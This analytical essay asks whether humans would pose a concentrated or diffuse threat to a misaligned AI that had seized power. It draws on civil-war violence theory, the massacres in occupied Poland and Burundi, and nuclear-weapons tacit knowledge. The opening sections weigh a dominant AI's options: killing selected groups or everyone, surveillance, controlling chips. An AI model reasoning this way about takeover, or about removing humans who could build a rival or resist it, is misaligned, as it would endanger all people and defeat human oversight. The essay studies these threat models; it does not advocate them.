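# Would a Dominant AI Face Danger from a Few Identifiable People or from Almost Anyone?

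## What it means for a threat to be concentrated or diffuse

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argue over whether an AI that had taken control of the world from humans would have a reason to kill the people still alive. One possible reason is self-protection, because humans who built one very capable AI could build another. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) lists this among the reasons to expect that everyone would die.

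If only some thousands of people know how to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given date, an AI guarding against a rival would seem to have reason to act against them but not against the other eight billion or so, such as a dairy farmer or a schoolchild. Self-protection would give it a reason to kill billions only if those people were also a danger to it, and it is not obvious that they are. Self-protection would lead to the deaths of the few if only they were dangerous, and to either death or surveillance for everyone if nearly anyone were.

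A threat is concentrated if almost all the danger comes from a small group of people whom an observer can identify. It is diffuse if the danger is spread so widely that removing any small group would leave much of it in place. A threat from a few dangerous people hidden in a crowd is neither, because removing them would end the danger but nobody knows who they are. Identifying them would make the threat concentrated.

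### The dominant AI and its possible rival

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers intended. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt uses "takeover" only for cases where misaligned AIs that answer to no human group seize effectively all the power of Earth's civilisations. This excludes cases where the AIs gain that power through deals with humans that they then largely keep. A dominant AI is the misaligned AI, or group of them acting together, that holds this power after a takeover.

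Scholars of international relations have recently taken up the idea. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state with a decisive lead in AI could turn the anarchy among states into a hierarchy, and that an AI far beyond human intelligence, once out of control, "might itself become the hierarch". They do not treat such a rise in AI's power as certain, and they cite sceptics who expect procurement, production and slow implementation to hold back even brilliant inventions. To ask who could threaten a dominant AI, we have to assume for the sake of argument that one exists.

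A rival AI is a second powerful AI, built by surviving humans, that could challenge the dominant one. An AI that took part in the takeover does not count. Several AIs might well divide the world among themselves and quarrel over the shares, but one commenter on Soares's post expects that they would still coordinate against humans, to whom they would look like a single power.

### Selective and indiscriminate killing

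The terms for killing a few people or many, "selective" and "indiscriminate" violence, come from the study of civil wars, above all from the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas and his 2006 book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*. *Killing Civilians in Civil War* (Brandsch 2020) quotes the book's definition: "Violence is selective when there is an intention to ascertain individual guilt." An armed group kills selectively when it looks for the person who informed on it and kills that person. *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2004) defines indiscriminate violence as violence against people chosen for their membership in a group, regardless of what they did individually. The group may be an ethnicity, a religion or the people who live in a certain place. Indiscriminate violence can therefore be carefully planned rather than random, as when an armed group kills everyone in one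 village and no one in the next.

Brandsch opens his book with a German company's reprisal in the Ukrainian village of Baranivka in November 1941. Partisans had killed two officers and a soldier there. The company's commanding officer demanded the names of those responsible and threatened to execute people at random. He got no names, so he picked ten men at random, and his soldiers shot them and burned most of the houses. Because he could not identify the guilty individuals, he chose victims by where they lived.

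An AI that killed every machine-learning engineer would be harder to classify. It would have chosen its victims by group, without checking what each one knew, but being in that profession is a far better sign of ability than living in a village is of guilt. Brandsch divides indiscriminate violence into "arbitrary" violence, which follows no targeting rule, and "group-selective" violence, which follows a rule about groups. He counts any two or more people whom the killer perceives as a distinct entity as a group, so killing the members of a profession would be group-selective. In Kalyvas's older terms, the killing would be indiscriminate, however well the AI had chosen the profession.

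Both scholars write about people who suffer for what they or their neighbours have done. An AI concerned about a rival would care less about what people have done than about what they could do. The definition of selective killing therefore has to include killing people for what they individually did or could do, although including "could do" causes problems later in this report.

Kalyvas's findings apply to an AI less well than his definitions do. Kalyvas (2012), in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, argues that indiscriminate violence tends to backfire because it drives civilians to seek protection from the other side, if they can. Under a dominant AI, they would have no other side to turn to, at least until someone built one. Kalyvas (2006), in *Concepts*, the first chapter of the book, also limits the theory to violence used to control a population, excluding violence used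 to exterminate one. His test is whether an actor intends to govern the people it targets, and a practical sign of this is whether they can save themselves by surrendering. If only one side does the killing and it does not intend to govern, he classifies the case under genocide and mass deportation.

A dominant AI with no use for human labour or obedience would belong under that heading. But it might still want to govern, if only to enforce one ban, on building a rival. Punishing a few people who had tried could deter the rest, and then much of what Kalyvas writes about coercion would apply again.

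Kalyvas's *A Theory of Selective Violence*, a later chapter of the same book, argues that selective violence requires detailed information, which armed groups get mainly from denunciations. Indiscriminate violence takes much less effort, and his chapter *A Logic of Indiscriminate Violence* finds it more likely where one side is far stronger than the other, or where information and resources are scarce. A dominant AI would be vastly stronger than its opponents, which favours indiscriminate killing, but it might also have better information than any secret police ever had, which favours selective killing.

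### Rebuilding and resisting

People could endanger a dominant AI by rebuilding (making a rival AI) or by resisting (fighting the AI in power or undermining its hold with whatever human means they have left). Soares has rebuilding in mind, and allows that humans without another AI might stand no chance. John Clark Levin, in a response to Greenblatt's notes, writes about resistance instead. He thinks people who saw the oceans about to boil away would fight desperately, and that unless they defeated the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, it would pursue extermination to remove the threat.

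The two dangers, resistance and rebuilding, may come from different people. Resistance depends on armies and the people who keep power grids and supply chains running, while rebuilding depends on researchers, engineers and computer chip makers.

Resistance and rebuilding also threaten the AI at different times. Resistance matters most while the AI's control is incomplete. Redwood Research's notes allow that an AI without total dominance might be at least slightly threatened by humans, and might improve its odds of keeping power by exterminating most of them. A commenter on Soares's post allows something similar for weak AI systems, but calls the consideration a rounding error for very powerful ones. Rebuilding can become a threat much later. A population that has lost every army and could not trouble the AI this year or next might still include people who build a rival forty years later.

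### Able now, able later, and known to be able

Discussions of either danger tend to conflate three questions: who can do the harm now, who could become able to do it given time, materials and teachers, and whether the AI can tell the dangerous people from the rest. A person's latent capability is what they cannot do now but could learn to do. It is the part of the problem that remains even when the AI has good information.

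Suppose a ruler wants nobody to leave an island of a thousand people, ten of whom can build a boat fit for the open sea. He knows exactly what each islander can do and could learn to do, and he removes the ten boatbuilders. Nobody left can build such a boat, but the island still has trees, axes, and people who remember what a hull looks like. Each of the other 990 could learn to build one. The danger therefore remains, spread across the whole island, even though the ruler can tell everyone apart perfectly.

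Even a perfect file that included the future would help the ruler less than it seems to, because he couldn't simply look up who will learn boatbuilding and remove only them. Who will learn depends on whom he has already removed. If Anna is going to take up boatbuilding because the islanders want fish from deep water, and the ruler removes her, the islanders will still want the fish, and Boris will take it up instead. The ruler can keep adding names to the list, but it may not be complete until it includes every islander.

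Calling selective targeting impossible "in principle", and not merely difficult, means that there is no small set of people whose removal would make the rest safe for the ruler, even if the ruler can easily find anyone it wants to target.

The claim applies only to a single round of killing, done in advance. A ruler who kept watching could wait until an islander felled a suitable tree, then act against that islander alone. That would be selective in Kalyvas's sense, and it could work indefinitely. The claim also assumes that the survivors could learn to build boats. Boatbuilding might depend on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pass on by practice and cannot fully write down. With all ten masters gone, the other 990 might for generations build only boats that sink.

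How much this matters depends on how long the ruler, or the AI, wants to be safe. If *N* people survive and each has a small chance *p* of acquiring a dangerous ability in any one year, then about *N* × *p* × *T* people acquire it over *T* years. Suppose an AI removes all 10,000 people who have the ability, out of a population of eight billion. If *p* is one in a million, about 8,000 people acquire the ability each year, and there are 10,000 again after about fifteen months. If *p* is one in a billion, only about eight people acquire it each year, and the same recovery takes about 1,250 years.

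These rates are invented, and the formula is crude. A real *p* would fall if the teachers and factories were gone, and some abilities are useful only in a large team with the right equipment. The formula does show that one population can pose a concentrated threat over a year and a diffuse one over a century. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a page on AISafety.info, moves from a concentrated threat to a diffuse one in a single sentence when it says that people in remote places would pose no threat to an AI, "at least as long as they didn't start rebuilding human civilization".

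### What a dominant AI could do about a threat

Even a fully diffuse threat does not by itself predict that everybody dies. A dominant AI could choose among several responses or combine them:

- It could remove a few people, by killing or confining them. This is enough against a concentrated threat. Against a diffuse one it buys time, and if the time horizon is short that may be all the AI needs.
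- It could remove everyone. This requires no information about individuals and would end both dangers for good. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) suggests efficiency as the motive, and compares the choice to executing a criminal, which takes fewer resources than jail.
- It could watch everyone and step in when somebody starts to build or to plot. Soares thinks this harder than killing, since people would try to subvert the monitoring. Another commenter beneath his post disagrees, and reckons that several superintelligent "AI police" for every human would not cost much relative to the energy that keeps the humans themselves alive.
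- It could control the materials. The island's ruler could burn the trees and leave the islanders alone, and an AI could hold all the advanced chips and the factories that make them. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would complicate this, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one.
- It could ignore the threat, or very nearly. One of the commenters estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and keep the chance of serious inconvenience from humanity well below one in a billion.

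The comparison with jail is less conclusive than it appears. Execution takes fewer resources than jail, so a jailer who puts no value on the prisoner would choose it. *Extinction Risks from AI* acknowledges that an AI would prefer jail only if it had absorbed some human values, which the paper's argument assumes is hard to bring about. But if the commenters' figures are roughly right, killing everyone would save so little that even a very faint preference for leaving people alive would outweigh it. Those figures are guesses from a forum discussion, and nobody has a way to measure such things.

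The argument that an AI would kill people for resources is separate, because it does not depend on whether they threaten it. Redwood Research's notes give three main reasons why people might die: killing helps the AI to take or keep power, its industrial expansion destroys what humans need to live, or it actively wants them dead. Only the first concerns danger from humans. An expanding industry that boiled the oceans, or took the biosphere apart for energy and material, would kill a remote band of foragers as surely as the staff of an AI laboratory. Proving that no survivor could ever build a rival AI would not reduce that risk. Nor is expecting everyone to die of industrial expansion a reason to think the dairy farmer dangerous.

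## Where human regimes have located threats, 1939 to 2004

No AI has yet had to work out which humans threaten it, but human rulers have, and some killed the people they identified. Early in the Second World War, Germany and the Soviet Union each decided that the danger in occupied Poland lay in its educated and military elite. In 1972, the government of Burundi came to a similar view of the elite among its Hutu majority. Governments fighting guerrillas have often treated whole rural populations as the danger instead. These cases offer some evidence on whether killing a small group makes a ruler safe, and whether the group targeted stays small.

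### Polish elites under two occupiers

For nearly two years before Germany invaded Poland in 1939, a unit of the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, compiled a secret register of more than 61,000 Poles, including political activists, scholars, actors and former officers. The register covered fewer than two in every thousand of Poland's about 35 million people.

In September 1939 the Germans began killing teachers, priests, physicians, officials and members of the upper classes in what they called the *Intelligenzaktion*. The purpose was to leave a population without leaders that would be docile and easy to exploit. A widely repeated figure for the dead is about 100,000, well above the number of names in the register. At Piaśnica, near the Baltic coast, German units shot between 12,000 and 14,000 people. Most were Polish intellectuals from the region, but the dead also included Jews, Czechs and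 patients from German mental hospitals. Nobody could have taken the patients for future leaders of a revolt, so fear of the Polish elite explains only part of even this massacre.

Hans Frank, who governed the part of occupied Poland that Germany had not annexed, ran what he called an "Extraordinary Pacification Operation" from March to July 1940, and his police killed about 7,000 more people. On one day in June they shot about 760 in the Brzask Forest, some from the local elite and some from underground organisations that had formed since the invasion. Frank had told his police chiefs on 30 May that Hitler wanted them to kill the leaders they had identified so far, then watch for anyone who took their place and remove those people too.

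He was right to expect replacements. By 1944 the main underground army had more than 300,000 members, and that summer it fought the Germans in Warsaw for 63 days. Teachers ran secret secondary schools and university courses throughout the occupation. The killings did not prevent resistance. They may well have weakened it, but nobody knows what it would have looked like if those people had lived.

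The Soviet Union, which occupied eastern Poland in the same month, already held many of the people it feared. In March 1940 Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the NKVD (the Soviet security police), asked the Soviet leadership for permission to shoot about 25,700 Polish prisoners. They were army officers, policemen, border guards, officials and landowners. Beria said they were committed enemies of Soviet power who were only waiting to be released so they could fight it. In April and May the NKVD shot 21,857 people, in the Katyn Forest and in prisons elsewhere. Poland commissioned its graduates as reserve officers, so the dead included many doctors, lawyers and teachers.

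The NKVD had files on these men and spared about 400 of those in its three main camps, some because it thought they might be useful. It therefore knew its victims individually, but it condemned most of them for their rank or occupation. That April it also deported their families to Soviet Central Asia, about 60,000 people who had not held such ranks or jobs themselves.

The Katyn massacre left the Poles short of officers. After Germany attacked the Soviet Union in 1941, Stalin agreed to let them raise an army from the surviving prisoners, and its commander kept asking where the missing officers were. Communists later ruled Poland until 1989, but the Red Army had put them in power, and it is hard to say how much the massacre contributed.

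Germany and the Soviet Union had opposed ideologies but picked out much the same people in Poland within a few months of each other. Their agreement is weaker evidence that occupiers tend to find elites dangerous than two independent choices would be, because German and Soviet officials were coordinating their policies towards Poland at the time.

### Burundi: from politicians to schoolchildren

René Lemarchand's *The Burundi Genocide* (2009) traces how the number of people Burundi's government treated as dangerous grew within seven years from dozens to more than a hundred thousand. The Tutsi minority dominated the country, though about 80 percent of people were Hutu. In 1965 Hutu candidates won 23 of the 33 seats in the national assembly, but the king appointed a prince as prime minister, and a group of Hutu attempted a coup. Tutsi units of the army and police arrested and shot 86 leading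 Hutu politicians and officers. In 1969 the authorities alleged a new plot, arrested 70 prominent Hutu and executed 19 of them.

Both purges struck people who already held some position. Few of them were left by April 1972, when a Hutu rebellion broke out in the south. According to accounts that Lemarchand considers reliable, three students instigated it. Students had replaced the dead politicians in under seven years, so the government's later fear of students had some basis, though its response was monstrous.

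The rebels killed perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people in the first week, most of them Tutsi. The government claimed there were 25,000 rebels, but Lemarchand doubts there were more than a few thousand. The army and the youth wing of the ruling party soon crushed them, and went on killing Hutu across the country until August. They took soldiers, civil servants, university students, secondary-school pupils and in some places primary-school children. Groups of soldiers appeared in classrooms and called out the Hutu students by name, helped by lists that Tutsi pupils had drawn up of their classmates. About 120 Hutu university students, a third of those enrolled, disappeared in this way. *Obedience and Selective Genocide in Burundi* (2015) describes the arrests as reaching Hutu who could read or were learning to.

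The definition of a Hutu changed too. Michael Hoyt, an American diplomat in the capital, reported in May that the army now classed a soldier as Hutu if he had one Hutu grandparent. Hoyt also had reliable reports that the authorities were executing Tutsi who urged restraint.

The government said it was putting down rebels who had themselves committed genocide, and its radio told people to hunt the "python in the grass". It did not say that schoolchildren were future enemies. Lemarchand infers from who died that the government meant to remove educated Hutu, along with the "potential elites" still at school, and so end any serious threat of rebellion for the foreseeable future. The inference is persuasive for the children, who could not have been accused of leading the rebels. It is less persuasive for the drivers, clerks and semi-skilled workers who also died. Lemarchand reports that many killers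 wanted their victims' furniture and cars, and that some Tutsi refugees from Rwanda killed out of revenge or fear.

When Lemarchand and a co-author called the killings a "selective genocide" in 1974, they were describing how the killers chose among Hutu. The killers' informants could name individuals within a single classroom, so the selection did not widen because they had trouble telling people apart. It probably widened because schools kept producing the kind of person the government feared. Killing officials would protect the government only until the students graduated, and killing the students would protect it only until the secondary pupils graduated. The same reasoning would eventually extend to every Hutu child who could be taught to read.

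The government stopped far short of that. Lemarchand first gives a toll of 200,000 to 300,000 and later a conservative one of 100,000 to 150,000. The country had about 3.5 million people, perhaps 2.8 million of them Hutu, so between 4 and 11 percent of the Hutu died. The surviving Hutu were mostly peasants, and for about the next twenty years Tutsi held every position of influence in the government, the army and the economy. Much of the regime's later security came from this exclusion and from the fear of another massacre, so it is hard to credit the killings alone.

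The government got sixteen years of peace, and Lemarchand writes that the perpetrators' calculation "proved entirely correct" over that period. But in 1980 Hutu refugees in Tanzanian camps founded a radical party, Palipehutu. In 1988, amid rumours of a coming massacre, peasants in two northern communes rioted after a local Tutsi notable provoked them, and killed hundreds of Tutsi. The army then killed between 20,000 and 30,000 Hutu, according to press reports. Europe and the United States pressed the government into reforms, and in 1993 voters elected a Hutu president, Melchior Ndadaye. Tutsi extremists murdered him that October, and an armed Hutu rebellion followed.

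The 1988 riots in Burundi needed no educated leadership, and the army suppressed them within weeks. Organised opposition took longer to return and was much harder to suppress, and it grew across a border where the army could not reach it.

### When the whole population counts as the danger

Other governments have seen ordinary people as the danger from the start. The title of *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) comes from Mao Zedong's comparison of guerrillas to fish and the people to the water they swim in. A conventional army has its own supply lines, whereas guerrillas often depend on local civilians for food, shelter and information. Guerrillas are also hard to find and defeat directly, so a government that cannot do so has an incentive to "drain the sea" by attacking the civilians who sustain them.

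Valentino and colleagues examined all 147 wars from 1945 to 2000 and found mass killing significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely where the guerrillas had strong, active local support or posed a major military threat to the regime. They conclude that mass killing is often a calculated military strategy rather than a product of hatred or indiscipline.

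The result depends on what counts as mass killing. Huth and Valentino, in a companion chapter on the same period, require at least 50,000 intentional deaths of noncombatants within five years. Katyn and Frank's operation of 1940 would both fall below that threshold, but would pass the threshold of 1,000 deaths that other researchers use. The higher threshold makes sense for a study of the worst killing, but it excludes the purges a regime carries out when it thinks the danger is confined to a few thousand people. The data can therefore show when governments turn on a population in war, but not how often they regard a threat as concentrated.

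The link with guerrilla war also applies to only some mass killing. Kalyvas (2016) notes that a book by Valentino distinguishes communist, ethnic and counter-guerrilla mass killing, and the image of the fish and the sea describes only the last. MacDonald (2023), in *Civilized Barbarism*, objects that *Draining the Sea* pools civil, interstate and colonial wars and so misses what is particular to the colonial ones. In his data on 193 colonial wars from 1816 to 2003, three-quarters of the states targeted civilians, compared with less than a third of states in interstate wars. Guerrilla tactics made this more likely, as *Draining the Sea* would predict, but so did a perceived racial difference between the two sides and the colonial state's reliance on settlers or local intermediaries. Governments' beliefs about who the enemy was, and not only the danger on the battlefield, therefore affected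 how many people they were prepared to treat as the enemy.

MacDonald adds a practical reason for attacking civilians: they are easier to find than rebels, and attacking them takes fewer resources than clearing and holding territory. This reason would be weaker for anyone who could find the rebels.

Whether such killing works is disputed. The common view is that indiscriminate violence backfires, but Downes's *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* offers the Second Anglo-Boer War (1899 to 1902) as a case where it helped the British win. Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal* (2018) quotes a statistical study by Gary Uzonyi and Richard Hanania of all civil wars between 1946 and 2006. They found that peace lasted longer after wars in which the government committed mass killing during the fighting, but that countries returned to conflict sooner when the government began mass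 killing after the war ended. They tried to account for governments choosing when to kill, but no statistical adjustment can fully do that.

A dominant AI that killed people to prevent a future rival would be doing so after its victory, which is the worse time to start according to this finding. But the finding probably has little bearing on such an AI. Post-war killing endangers a government because survivors take up arms again, and people facing a dominant AI might have no effective weapons.

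The civilians in *Draining the Sea* are also dangerous in a different way from the pupils in Burundi. A farmer who feeds guerrillas contributes to the threat now, with abilities he already has, and would contribute nothing if the guerrillas disappeared. He resembles the ordinary people who might sustain resistance to an AI. A pupil does nothing against the government yet, and is more like someone who might one day help to build a rival. Evidence that governments attack civilians who support guerrillas therefore does not show that they fear people who might become dangerous later.

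### How far the comparison with an AI holds

In both countries, new leaders replaced some of those killed, though at very different speeds. Poland had a large underground within a few years. In Burundi, students were leading a rebellion less than seven years after the first purge. After the far larger killing of 1972, exiles took eight years to found a radical party, and no Hutu won the presidency for twenty-one years. Killing more of the likely successors seems to have delayed replacement longer.

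The widening of categories should carry over as well, because it comes from wanting lasting safety rather than from anything peculiar to Burundi. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, used the same reasoning in October 1943 when he told Nazi party leaders that his men were murdering Jewish children along with their parents because the children would grow up to take revenge. That genocide grew out of a racist ideology, and the supposed threat from the victims was a fantasy. Even so, his excuse shows that an appeal to future danger has no natural age limit, so anyone who accepts it for students needs a further reason not to extend it to infants.

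These governments usually needed most of their subjects alive. The Germans wanted Poles to work for them, and a government in Burundi that had killed every Hutu would have had hardly any farmers left. Their restraint towards the majority is poor evidence that the majority was harmless. An AI with no use for human labour would lack this reason for restraint. But it might be able to watch the schools far more closely than any army could, which would remove much of the reason to kill the pupils.

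An AI would not face everything that undid these regimes. Burundi's opposition regrouped in Tanzania, and foreign governments forced reforms on Burundi's rulers. Poland's occupiers lost or gained ground through a world war. After a complete takeover, there would be no neighbouring state to shelter exiles and no outside power to apply pressure.

In all of these cases, somebody also decided to kill. Many rulers have feared an elite and bought it off, exiled it or given it seats in parliament, but those episodes do not appear in histories of massacre. The cases can show what happened after rulers killed people they thought dangerous, but they provide very little evidence of how likely a ruler is to do so.

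The largest difference between these cases and a dominant AI's is what people would need to become a threat. The Germans, the Soviets and the rulers of Burundi feared people who might organise others, which takes a grievance and someone whom people will follow. The massacres themselves created grievances, and Lemarchand regards Hutu radicalism as fundamentally a by-product of the 1972 killings. Building a rival AI would take technical skill and equipment, which a grievance cannot supply. Refugees could found a political party in a Tanzanian camp with almost nothing, but they could not have trained a chip designer there.

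## Whether a technology dies with its experts: nuclear weapons since 1945

Building a nuclear weapon takes physicists, engineers and expensive factories, so the history of nuclear weapons is a better guide than the history of revolts to what survivors would need to build a rival AI. Few people have ever been able to design a nuclear weapon. If that ability would die with them, the threat is concentrated in those few people, and a ruler who feared it could end it by removing them.

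The conventional view is that the ability to build nuclear weapons would survive the loss of its experts. One group of American scholars likened the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire, which nobody can undo. MacKenzie and Spinardi, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that people could, in a qualified sense, uninvent the bomb.

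### The argument for uninvention

Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words, equations or computer files. It lasts as long as its records do, and most of the explicit knowledge about nuclear weapons has been public for decades. Tacit knowledge exists only in the people who practise it. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996) gives the example of riding a bicycle, which we teach children by showing them how and letting them try, even if they fall.

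MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that making nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, which decays when people stop practising and dies out if no new generation learns it from the old one. If all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, some of the knowledge needed to make a bomb would disappear even if every drawing and textbook survived.

People could still build a bomb after that, but they would have to repeat much of the original trial and error rather than simply copy an earlier bomb. Relearning a lost skill is not necessarily easier than learning it the first time. How much this matters depends on how much of the work requires tacit knowledge.

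### What designers and later programmes needed

When the United States set up its Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1943, physicists already understood the basic science. The future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner warned Edward Teller not to join, because once there was enough plutonium the rest would be easy. The first plan called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi say technological skill is just as important as knowledge of nuclear physics.

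Los Alamos shows that knowing the physics was not enough to build a bomb. The missing knowledge may not have been tacit, since the physicists might simply have lacked explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had in their textbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this but think the history suggests that the missing knowledge was tacit, though historians had not studied it with their question in mind.

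Their more direct evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer with a background in the right physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to write a classified textbook of everything he knew and found he could not. Another said that the computer models accounted for 95 percent of what happens in an explosion at best, and sometimes only half. For the rest, designers relied on judgement, which they acquired by working beside senior colleagues and seeing their own predictions fail in tests. In the late 1980s, one interviewee put the number of good designers in the United States at about fifty, and another at about seventy.

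Many of these witnesses had a motive to stress their own judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and wanted to show that computers could not replace tests. But laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to claim that their programs were enough. A bigger limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons with very thin margins for error. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that judgement may matter less for simpler weapons, which tolerate more error.

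The history of later national programmes is a separate check on whether drawings are enough. If they were, a country that had them should have finished quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled the dates below, and several of the starting dates are approximate.

| Country | Start | First explosion | Years | Help with design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
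| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A spy's diagram and description of the American bomb |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | A few papers that Soviet advisers left behind |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unclear |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb but still had to redo the calculations and experiments. When its leader, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people to staff the design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. Britain tried to copy the same bomb with the help of people who had worked on it. In 1944 British planners had imagined a postwar atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, over 1,000 of them on weapons.

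American officials said that China later gave Pakistan the full design of a bomb China had already tested, but that Pakistan still took several years to master it. Iraq spent heavily from the mid-1970s and bought computers and modern industrial equipment abroad, but it had no weapon when the Gulf War ended the effort in 1991. This was partly because Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. Inspectors also found that the programme lacked skilled people.

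Other parts of the record fit the argument less well. Every country in the table seems to have succeeded in its first test, although most of these teams had never worked with anyone who had designed a bomb. Livermore, the second American laboratory, failed in its first tests despite having full access to the files at Los Alamos, but it had deliberately tried something new. The hydrogen bomb also spread faster than the atomic bomb had. The United States took seven years to get from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three. Only France, at eight years, was slower.

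The comparison also combines the time spent designing a weapon with the time spent making the material for it. Every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, usually at far greater expense than the design work, and nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how many years it takes to design a nuclear weapon.

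### Three physicists and a library

Livermore had already tried to find that out. In the spring of 1964 it asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, as a country without access to secrets would have to. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the analysts' term for whichever country would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American records, has assembled what the government has released about the experiment.

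Livermore began the project with two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They worked part-time, with access to the laboratory's computers and its unclassified library. The managers had allowed one year, but Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, nearly three years after the start. A "hypothetical test" of the design followed in April 1967.

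James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the final report, told them that their bomb would have exploded with a force of roughly the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. It was too big for a missile, but an aircraft could have carried it. They had chosen the harder of the two types of bomb that the United States used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and acknowledged that they could have finished the other much sooner. They were confident that their design did not need a test, but they saw no way to design a hydrogen bomb without one.

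This is hard to reconcile with the designers' claim that training one of them takes ten years, at least for a simple weapon. It is also the clearest example of latent capability in the nuclear record. None of the three would have appeared on a list of weapons designers drawn up in 1963, so a ruler who killed everyone on that list would have left all three alive and the library they used intact.

When someone at a later briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory was highly selective and these three were in the top quartile of American physicists with PhDs. That quartile is still a far larger group than fifty or seventy designers.

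They also had help from experienced bomb designers, which survivors would not have if all such designers were dead. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that when the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and an intermediary passed the description to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result. The managers insisted on written communication so that nobody could give anything away with a raised eyebrow. But the designers were still answering questions that a real programme has to answer by building things and watching them fail.

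Nobody in the experiment built the bomb. The experiment's report estimated that a plant to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what else a country needs, including specialists in materials and electronics and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Much of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe belongs to these specialists and institutions, so their argument is compatible with the experiment. A few able people could recover the design from a library, but a country would still need a large workforce to learn how to build the bomb.

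### Losing and recovering Fogbank

The United States has forgotten how to make part of a nuclear weapon. Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. In the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76 but no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the expert staff had retired or left, according to an official audit quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*.

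*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent $69 million on the problem of making Fogbank and finished its first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. By then the agency had recovered the skill. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA announced that it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008.

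Lost knowledge caused only part of that delay. NNSA had recognised the risk early and planned a new factory, but it opened about a year late because the schedule was unrealistic, officials disagreed about safety rules, and the manager of the warhead programme had no authority over construction. The agency also failed to use an existing pilot plant as planned, so it missed chances to improve the process before full production. GAO concludes that better management might have avoided the delay and extra cost. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, also blames poor management. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that favours disarmament, goes further in *Curating the Stockpile* and claims that the recovery took only some emphasis on restarting production.

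*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, Los Alamos's account of the episode, traces the difficulty of remaking Fogbank to an impurity in one of the ingredients. The original process had depended on the impurity, and modern cleaning methods removed it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so even excellent records might have left it out. Once the laboratory had found the cause, it could write it down, which made the knowledge less dependent on particular people than before.

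Conditions for recovery were about as favourable as they could be. The United States still had its weapons laboratories, some of the old records, warheads that contained the material, and a large budget. The loss also involved only one material, not a whole weapon.

In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a broader loss could happen by accident, because countries were about to stop testing and the designers who had learned from tests would retire. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, American laboratories have since tried to prevent this by using supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion to recruit and train new designers, and senior managers maintain that this builds judgement much as testing did. Others disagree, and only a return to testing could settle the question.

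### The killing of Iranian scientists

American weapons experts retired over decades, while Iran lost some of its nuclear scientists to assassination. Assassins killed four people linked to Iran's nuclear programme between 2010 and 2012 and a fifth in November 2020. Western officials regarded the fifth as the head of Iran's past weapons work. Israel killed many more during its war with Iran in June 2025. Israel's ambassador to France told the Associated Press that month that at least 14 scientists had died.

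Iran's programme grew after the earlier deaths. In April 2021, five months after the fifth killing, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet. This does not prove that anyone had taken over from the dead weapons specialists, because enriching uranium and designing a weapon take different skills. American intelligence and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, had also both concluded that Iran ended its organised weapons effort in 2003.

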